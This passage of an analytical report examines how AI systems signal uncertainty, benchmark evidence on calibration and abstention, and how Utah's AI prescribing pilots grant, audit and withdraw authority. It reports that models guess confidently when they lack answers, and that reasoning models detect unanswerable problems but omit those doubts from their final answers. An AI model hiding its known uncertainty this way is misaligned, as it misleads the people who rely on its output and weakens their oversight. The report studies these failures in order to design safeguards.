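| Claimants who wait although the recommendation was right | 80 | 505 |

Flagging four times as many claims should in theory catch more errors, but it leaves more of them in the final decisions. This could get worse over time, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in five out of six flagged files has good reason to expect nothing wrong in the next one.

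### From a disclaimer to a locked step

A signal can take several forms, and they differ in what a busy caseworker learns and in what happens if she ignores it.

| Form | What it tells her about this claim | What happens if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Nothing | The recommendation takes effect |
| Worded caveat, such as "I'm not sure, but" | That there is some doubt | The recommendation takes effect |
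| Probability | How much doubt there is, if the model is calibrated | The recommendation takes effect |
| Abstention | That there is no recommendation, but not always why | The claim waits |
| Structured field that blocks the next step | The ground and the missing evidence | The step stays locked |

A standing disclaimer can still help by telling new caseworkers about the tool, but only abstention and the structured field change what happens by default. Abstention can go wrong if the office treats a missing recommendation as a refusal, or if staff keep asking until the model gives an answer. The structured field takes more work to build because the software that issues payments and notices has to read and follow it.

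#### How readers respond to worded doubt

Written caveats are the easiest signal for a language model to produce, and they influence people. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong. For some, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

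| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no caveats | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person caveats | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal caveats | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person caveats made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. The impersonal ones seemed to do the same, but their effect was not statistically significant. Neither version eliminated overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no AI answer did much better than people who saw one, with or without caveats.

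The researchers placed the caveats at random, so a caveat was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. The caveats still helped, apparently because they made people check, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Among participants who saw first-person caveats, a caveat raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those differences held elsewhere, a randomly placed caveat would help only with a system that was wrong more than about 26% of the time. It would do slightly more harm than good with the benefits office's model, which is wrong 10% of the time, but a caveat on the 150 flagged claims, where 47% of recommendations are wrong, would help. The 26% is only a rough guide, because the differences come from an exploratory analysis of a small number of questions, but it shows why caveats need to appear where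 errors are likely.

The exact words also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
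| I am certain it's | 96% |

Few writers would intend a difference of 16 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". The 4% also looks very different from the results of Kim and colleagues, whose participants still agreed with 73% of the answers with a first-person caveat. But Kim and colleagues counted everyone who ended up with the AI's answer, including people who had checked it. An office that wants a caveat to mean "do not act on this yet" cannot assume readers will take it that way.

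Caveats can also lead people to trust output that lacks them. One of Kim's participants wrote that if the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was right most of the time. In the benefits office, someone who reasoned this way would accept the 30 unflagged errors.

### Why language models guess

These signals are useful only if the model produces them in the right cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models discourages this. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose among training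 methods partly by such scores, so they tend to keep those that produce guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings help train models often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score from answering is

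*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is the office's threshold rule in the form of an exam.

A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, demonstrates the incentive on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut right answers from 49% to 42%. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, calculated by subtracting the reported net scores from these figures. An office that cares about errors would accept fewer right answers for that reduction, but the model would score lower in a ranking by accuracy.

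GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were told the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. All four withheld more answers as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

#### Confidence and abstention in recent tests

Newer models have more knowledge but still guess when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test of factual knowledge that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. In recent results, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right, but its overall score was 46. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 10%, so it guessed about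 two times in three when it lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54. It was not among the three most accurate entries, which all got at least 66% right, so by the same arithmetic it answered at most about 12% of questions wrongly. A benefits office might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because it gives fewer wrong answers, even though it also gives fewer right ones.

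Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right gives mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability that each answer was right. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from picking at random and always stating 25%.

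A well-calibrated model can fail the comparison with random picking, because the Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.24 would count as a failure. No calibrated model can score above 0.25, and Flash-Lite did, so its probabilities were misleading. An office that wants to know how well calibrated a model is should test it on the office's own claims.

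Models do worse when the right response is to say that a question has no definite answer. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 such questions, including some that lack essential details, some that rest on a false premise and some that depend on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues counted any response without a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for details. The models they tested often answered when they should have abstained, but rarely made the opposite mistake. On one set of medical questions they almost never abstained. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

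Training models to reason step by step made this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, and that it fell even in mathematics. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not report it. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the same mechanism may still operate because developers still reward models for answers that a program can check.

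A caseworker who sees only the final recommendation would miss doubts expressed in the model's reasoning, so the office could have software search the reasoning for them. That would catch more, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it also produced more false alarms, because some models' reasoning routinely includes expressions of doubt.

Tests of abstention also need to count how often a model defers when it should answer, since a model that always defers would never answer when it should defer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) measures both errors in medicine. Doctors wrote some of its questions to penalise confident advice where a refusal, a request for details or a referral would be safer. On those questions, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 had negative average scores, meaning that the penalties for harmful advice outweighed the credit for useful advice.

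### Keeping the threshold outside the model

A model may also abstain at the wrong level of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's abstentions were much more closely related to its confidence than to the difficulty of the question. It withheld about half of its answers when its confidence was around 77%. A single built-in threshold cannot suit both decisions in the earlier example with perfect reviewers, where the office needed 80% confidence to approve a claim and about 99% to refuse one.

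Stating a threshold for abstaining in the instructions does not ensure that a model applies it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When they were also told to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the wording and not to the number, so a high abstention rate alone does not show that a model has become properly cautious.

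Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, which left them only two numbers to compare, but they still barely responded to the threshold. The four larger models in the follow-up by Kalai's team did adjust to the penalty, so size or newer training probably helps. But an office should not assume that a model has applied a threshold just because its instructions contain one.

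The office can ask the model for a probability, correct it using past claims with known outcomes, and apply the threshold in its own program, since ordinary software compares two numbers reliably. Raising the threshold then always produces fewer automatic decisions, and the office can set different thresholds for approvals and refusals without changing the model. Moon tried this by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was right. At a threshold of 50%, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. However, when Moon based the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%. The office would have to base the correction on its own claims and redo it when those claims change.

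Other models can provide a second signal. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes software that has several models check each output against legal requirements and sends it to a person if they strongly disagree. The idea is sensible if the models make different mistakes, but models that make the same mistake will not disagree. Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the cases that need a person. The four small models in the study matched human labels only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

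### What the developers' rules require

Developers' usage policies restrict how customers may use AI in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to automate such decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, credit, medicine and essential government services. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields such as social welfare, unless a person supervises them. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in fields such as healthcare, insurance and housing before they reach a consumer, but this requirement does not cover dealings between businesses. Anthropic also forbids customers to use its models to decide parole or sentencing.

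A benefits office that let one of these models refuse claims by itself could therefore lose its account. But the contract is between the office and the developer, so a claimant would probably struggle to enforce it. The developer may also never learn that the model decided the claims, because the office's request looks the same whether or not a caseworker reads the reply. "Human review" could also mean either reading the file carefully or just clicking to approve the model's output.

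Other documents describe how the model itself should behave, and developers use them in training. In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also wants models to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app are meant to prevent inaccurate answers that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances.

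These guidelines influence a model but don't guarantee what it will do, as the test results show. The customer has a contractual duty to arrange a review, and the trained model tends to express doubt, but neither the contract nor the guidelines stop a payment system from acting on an unreviewed output, so the office has to build that safeguard.

### A signal for a benefits case

Robodebt raised a false debt of A$5,850 against the shop worker by averaging an employer's record that gave only a yearly total. A model that read the same record could have signalled that its output must not settle the case.

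| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Output on hold | Apparent overpayment of A$5,850 | Model |
| Ground | Missing input: the employer's record gives one total for the whole year | Model |
| Missing evidence | What she earned in each fortnight on benefit | Model |
| What would resolve it | Payslips, or payroll records with the dates she worked | Model |
| Who must obtain it | The agency, from the employer | Case system |
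| Action blocked | Creating a debt, adding a penalty, or taking money from wages or tax refunds | Case system |
| Action still allowed | Continuing her benefit and requesting records | Case system |
| Who can lift the block | An officer with authority to decide the facts, after attaching the evidence | Case system |
| If nobody acts within 30 days | The file goes to a supervisor, and there is still no debt | Case system |

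If the payroll records show that the shop worker stopped work before she claimed, the officer recalculates the overpayment as zero and closes the file. If they show that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefit, the officer can lift the block and consider a debt. A warning on the notice that the figure might be inaccurate would have left the debt in force, and she would have had to look for payslips.

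The agency should not rely on the model to flag the gap every time. The case system can use a fixed rule to apply the same block whenever a proposed debt has no fortnightly earnings attached. The model's signal is then most useful for gaps that no rule covers, such as a payslip that seems to belong to someone else.

The block names particular actions because stopping everything would also stop the recipient's benefit, and she would lose it because the agency was missing evidence. In a Medicaid renewal, the blocked action would be ending coverage. Requiring the officer to attach evidence makes it harder to clear a block with one click, though a hurried officer could still attach the wrong document.

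Sometimes the evidence will not exist because the employer has closed or lost its records. The officer then has to decide whether the agency can prove a debt without that evidence. If not, the block should stay and the agency should close the case without a debt.

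## Granting, checking and withdrawing binding authority

If officers at a benefits office keep lifting the blocks on one kind of claim and almost never find a mistake, the office might reasonably let the software settle those claims alone. It can widen the software's authority in stages, and go back a stage if the results get worse.

| Stage | Who settles the case | What the office can learn | Main weakness |
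|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff, who do not see the output | How often software and staff differ when neither influences the other | Nobody sees what the software's decisions would have led to |
| Review before release | A person who approves each output | Which outputs a reviewer would stop | The reviewer may agree out of automation bias |
| Review afterwards | The software, and a person checks every case later | What happens when outputs take effect | The check may come after the harm |
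| Sampling | The software, and a person checks some cases | Whether the error rate is changing | Rare errors can escape the sample |

Some British hospitals ran X-ray software for a year without letting it affect care, a practice called silent running. An office that skips this step will find it hard to tell later whether reviewers agree with the software because it is right or because they have seen its answer.

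### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah publishes its agreements with AI companies, so outsiders can follow this process there. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement.

In January 2026 an AI system from Doctronic began handling prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a pharmacy database for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

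The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases of doctors' review for prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, check every renewal after it was issued for the next 1,000, and then review 5% to 10% of renewals a month. The plan didn't include a silent phase, in which the AI runs on real cases but its output isn't used. Instead, Doctronic offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But that study tested the choice of treatment for a new complaint, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

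The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement too late and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen when the software began to act alone.

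#### What the first results measured

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

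These figures work out to about 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepted 655, the second accepted about 43 more, and about 22 remained in doubt. The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also give the second doctor a random sample of the renewals the first had accepted.

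The AI passed the other 280 requests to a doctor, who thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of them. Too much caution is safer than too little at this stage, although some of those patients may have waited longer for their medicine.

The results come from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a planned operation, the doctor might not know about it either, and both could approve a dangerous renewal. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement with the AI may be ordinary differences of opinion among doctors.

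#### Nolla Health

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start a treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state approved Nolla Health's software for prescribing acne treatments. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the software can choose only from approved topical treatments.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review for Nolla's AI prescriptions. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a person. To advance,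 Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Doctronic's original agreement named its benchmarks but set no numbers for them, so Nolla's numerical benchmarks are an improvement. But the state also has to define what counts as the AI agreeing with a doctor. Under Nolla's standard, Doctronic would fail if the state counted only matches with the first doctor (91%) and pass if it counted matches with either doctor (97%).

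Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before late December. No results seem to be public yet. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. How much evidence those tests add depends on who judged the answers and how many were wrong.

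### What a clean record proves

Suppose Nolla's doctors find no errors at all in the first 100 cases. The software could still have an error rate above zero and have been lucky. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

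| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone doesn't show that. Nolla can also advance if doctors disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, because that meets the 95% target, but the upper bound on the disagreement rate is then about 10%.

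The formula assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound after 100 cases with no noticed errors is about 6%. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but Doctronic's chief executive says many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 250 renewals come from 100 patients, and the software handles one patient's kidney disease incorrectly, it may repeat the mistake for all of that patient's drugs. The 250 renewals are then weaker evidence than renewals from 250 separate patients would be.

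### Rare harms, small groups and new versions

An agreement rate counts a disagreement about whether to order another blood test the same as one that leads to a fatal bleed, though the bleed matters much more. Suppose one in 1,000 blood thinner renewals causes a serious bleed that a careful doctor would have prevented. The chance of seeing no such bleed is 90% in 100 cases and 61% in 500. Nolla's requirement of no serious adverse events would therefore do little to detect a harm this rare, though acne creams are less likely to cause serious harm.

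Officials can limit software's authority over the riskiest drugs without waiting for thousands of cases, even if nobody has seen it make a mistake, because doctors already know a lot about which drugs are dangerous and why. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the software to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and to send the patient to a doctor after any "yes". It also wanted a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

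Small groups cause a similar problem. Redness can be harder to see in photographs of dark skin. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin and the software makes no mistakes with them, the exact upper bound on its error rate for that group is still about 26%. Someone who saw only the overall record of 100 correct cases would miss this uncertainty.

Utah has already changed one of its rules in this direction. According to the state's FAQ, Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. If a group had no errors in those 250, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2%. A group can still mix common drugs with rare ones, so the state might also require a minimum number of cases for the riskiest drug in each group.

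When the software changes, its earlier record may not fully apply to the new version. Doctronic's other chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. It would then approve the kinds of cases it used to pass to a doctor, and its record on approvals would include few cases like them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that companies may change a tool significantly after its adoption with less scrutiny than it got at first.

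A company doesn't have to repeat the full review after every small repair to its software. It can run the new version on stored cases and ask doctors to examine only those where the answer changed. If 590 of 600 answers stay the same, the doctors have ten to examine. This works less well for software that interviews patients, because the new version might have asked different questions, and the stored conversations contain no answers to them. A new version of such software should go through at least a short period of review before release.

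The agreements give Utah some control over such changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow an agreed protocol and all the parties to approve any amendment in writing. A new model that follows the same protocol might not count as an amendment, so an agreement should name the model version it covers.

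### Taking authority back

Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but officials may hesitate to do so once patients depend on the service and the state has publicly defended it. A trigger agreed in advance makes it harder for them to hesitate. According to the state's FAQ, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage. That rule is useful in the early stages, but it does not establish when a company that has reached the last stage must return to an earlier one.

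Suppose doctors check a random 100 prescriptions each month, and the state accepts an error rate of 1%. The state could require a return to full review whenever the doctors find four or more errors in a month. Software that errs 1% of the time would trigger this rule by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the software would trigger the rule within one month 74% of the time and within two months 93% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two errors would catch the change sooner, but would also return acceptable software to full review in about one month in four.

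For severe harm, the trigger should be a single case. The state can't rely on a monthly sample to find that case, because a small sample can miss rare errors for months, as with the cleared X-rays. Reviewing every reported side effect helps if patients report them and somebody connects them to the prescription.

Someone outside the company also has to check the figures. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. A sample of ordinary patients would probably miss those vulnerabilities, so an audit needs to test both ordinary use and deliberate misuse.

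Withdrawing binding authority also requires people who can take over the decisions. A clinic that has cut its doctors' hours because the software handles renewals cannot immediately go back to having doctors review every case. It would have to keep some spare capacity or accept a queue, and a state that knows this may leave bad software running.

### Why appeals are a poor alarm

Few people appeal refusals in American health insurance, which suggests that an office can't rely on appeals to reveal its software's mistakes. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, refused about 4.1 million requests for advance approval in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed about 11.5% of those refusals, and the plans reversed just over 80% of the ones they reconsidered. In plans sold on the federal marketplace, people appealed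 fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of those they reconsidered.

About 9% of the Medicare Advantage refusals were reversed on appeal, about 2% were upheld, and the other 88% or so were never appealed. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to nearly 98%, if they were all wrong. Even the 9% is uncertain, because a plan may reverse a reasonable refusal after a doctor sends a missing document.

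The reversal rate among appealed decisions is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among the rest, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A low appeal rate is not evidence of accuracy either. Suppose two systems each refuse 1,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 20, and half of those claimants appeal. The second wrongly refuses 200, and one in 20 of those claimants appeals. Each system produces ten justified appeals, although the second makes ten times as many mistakes.

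People may fail to appeal because they are ill, do not understand the decision letter, cannot wait for an answer or hear of the decision too late, as did some of the people Michigan's software accused of fraud. A company that profits from refusals, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, can gain from these obstacles.

Wrongful approvals lead to even fewer appeals. A patient who asks Doctronic for a blood thinner and gets it has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. The pilot lets pharmacists send any renewal to a doctor, which partly makes up for this, but a pharmacist may not know what the patient told the software.

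Appeals still matter because they correct individual cases and can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. When a decision is reversed on appeal, the office should search for other cases with the same fault. Centrelink failed to do this when tribunals rejected Robodebt's averaging. To estimate the error rate, the office also needs to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

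### Three tests for granting authority

Agencies that know a system's error rate still have to decide how good the system must be. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the law professor Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that agencies should compare software with the people and procedures it would replace, which also have serious faults. They discuss three ways to decide whether to switch to software: the balancing test that American courts use for due process, cost-benefit analysis, and a checklist for comparing the two processes.

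The balancing test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings. It decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough.

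Under the same test, whether to require human review of software that stops benefits depends on how many wrongful decisions the review would prevent and whether that is worth the expense. This suits the problem because a review that corrects few errors has little value, even if the claimant has a great deal at stake. But the test doesn't assign weights to these factors, and judges can underestimate the harm of waiting. According to the dissent, the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped. The Court also faced the problem with appeal figures, since the two sides put forward reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted.

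Cost-benefit analysis also counts people who are not part of the case. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, so a slow but careful renewal process also harms people. Doctronic's chief executive attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and faster renewals would remove only part of that. In its early update, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A large possible benefit can therefore make a weak argument look strong. The total can also hide who is harmed, for example if thousands of people save an afternoon and one person has a fatal bleed.

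The checklist covers whether the software would do better than the existing process on each thing that matters, such as accuracy, speed, consistency and the ability to explain a result. Utah's memorandum makes this kind of comparison. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. Officials replied that doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can provide emergency refills based on the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care doctor whose records Doctronic could request. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video consultation.

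That comparison is useful because it describes what doctors and pharmacists really do. But the officials admitted that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's software can do neither. The choice of comparison also matters. The software may be worse than a careful family doctor, about as good as a hurried one, and much better than running out of blood pressure tablets, so a state that always picked the weakest alternative could approve almost anything.

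A public agency in the United States that takes away someone's benefits must by law provide due process, and a favourable cost-benefit analysis cannot replace it. The checklist suits Utah's pilots better, since the patient is choosing a private service and can still see a doctor. Whichever test an office uses, it will have to guess many of the figures at first. It should repeat the test after each stage, using the error rates, delays and harms it has measured.
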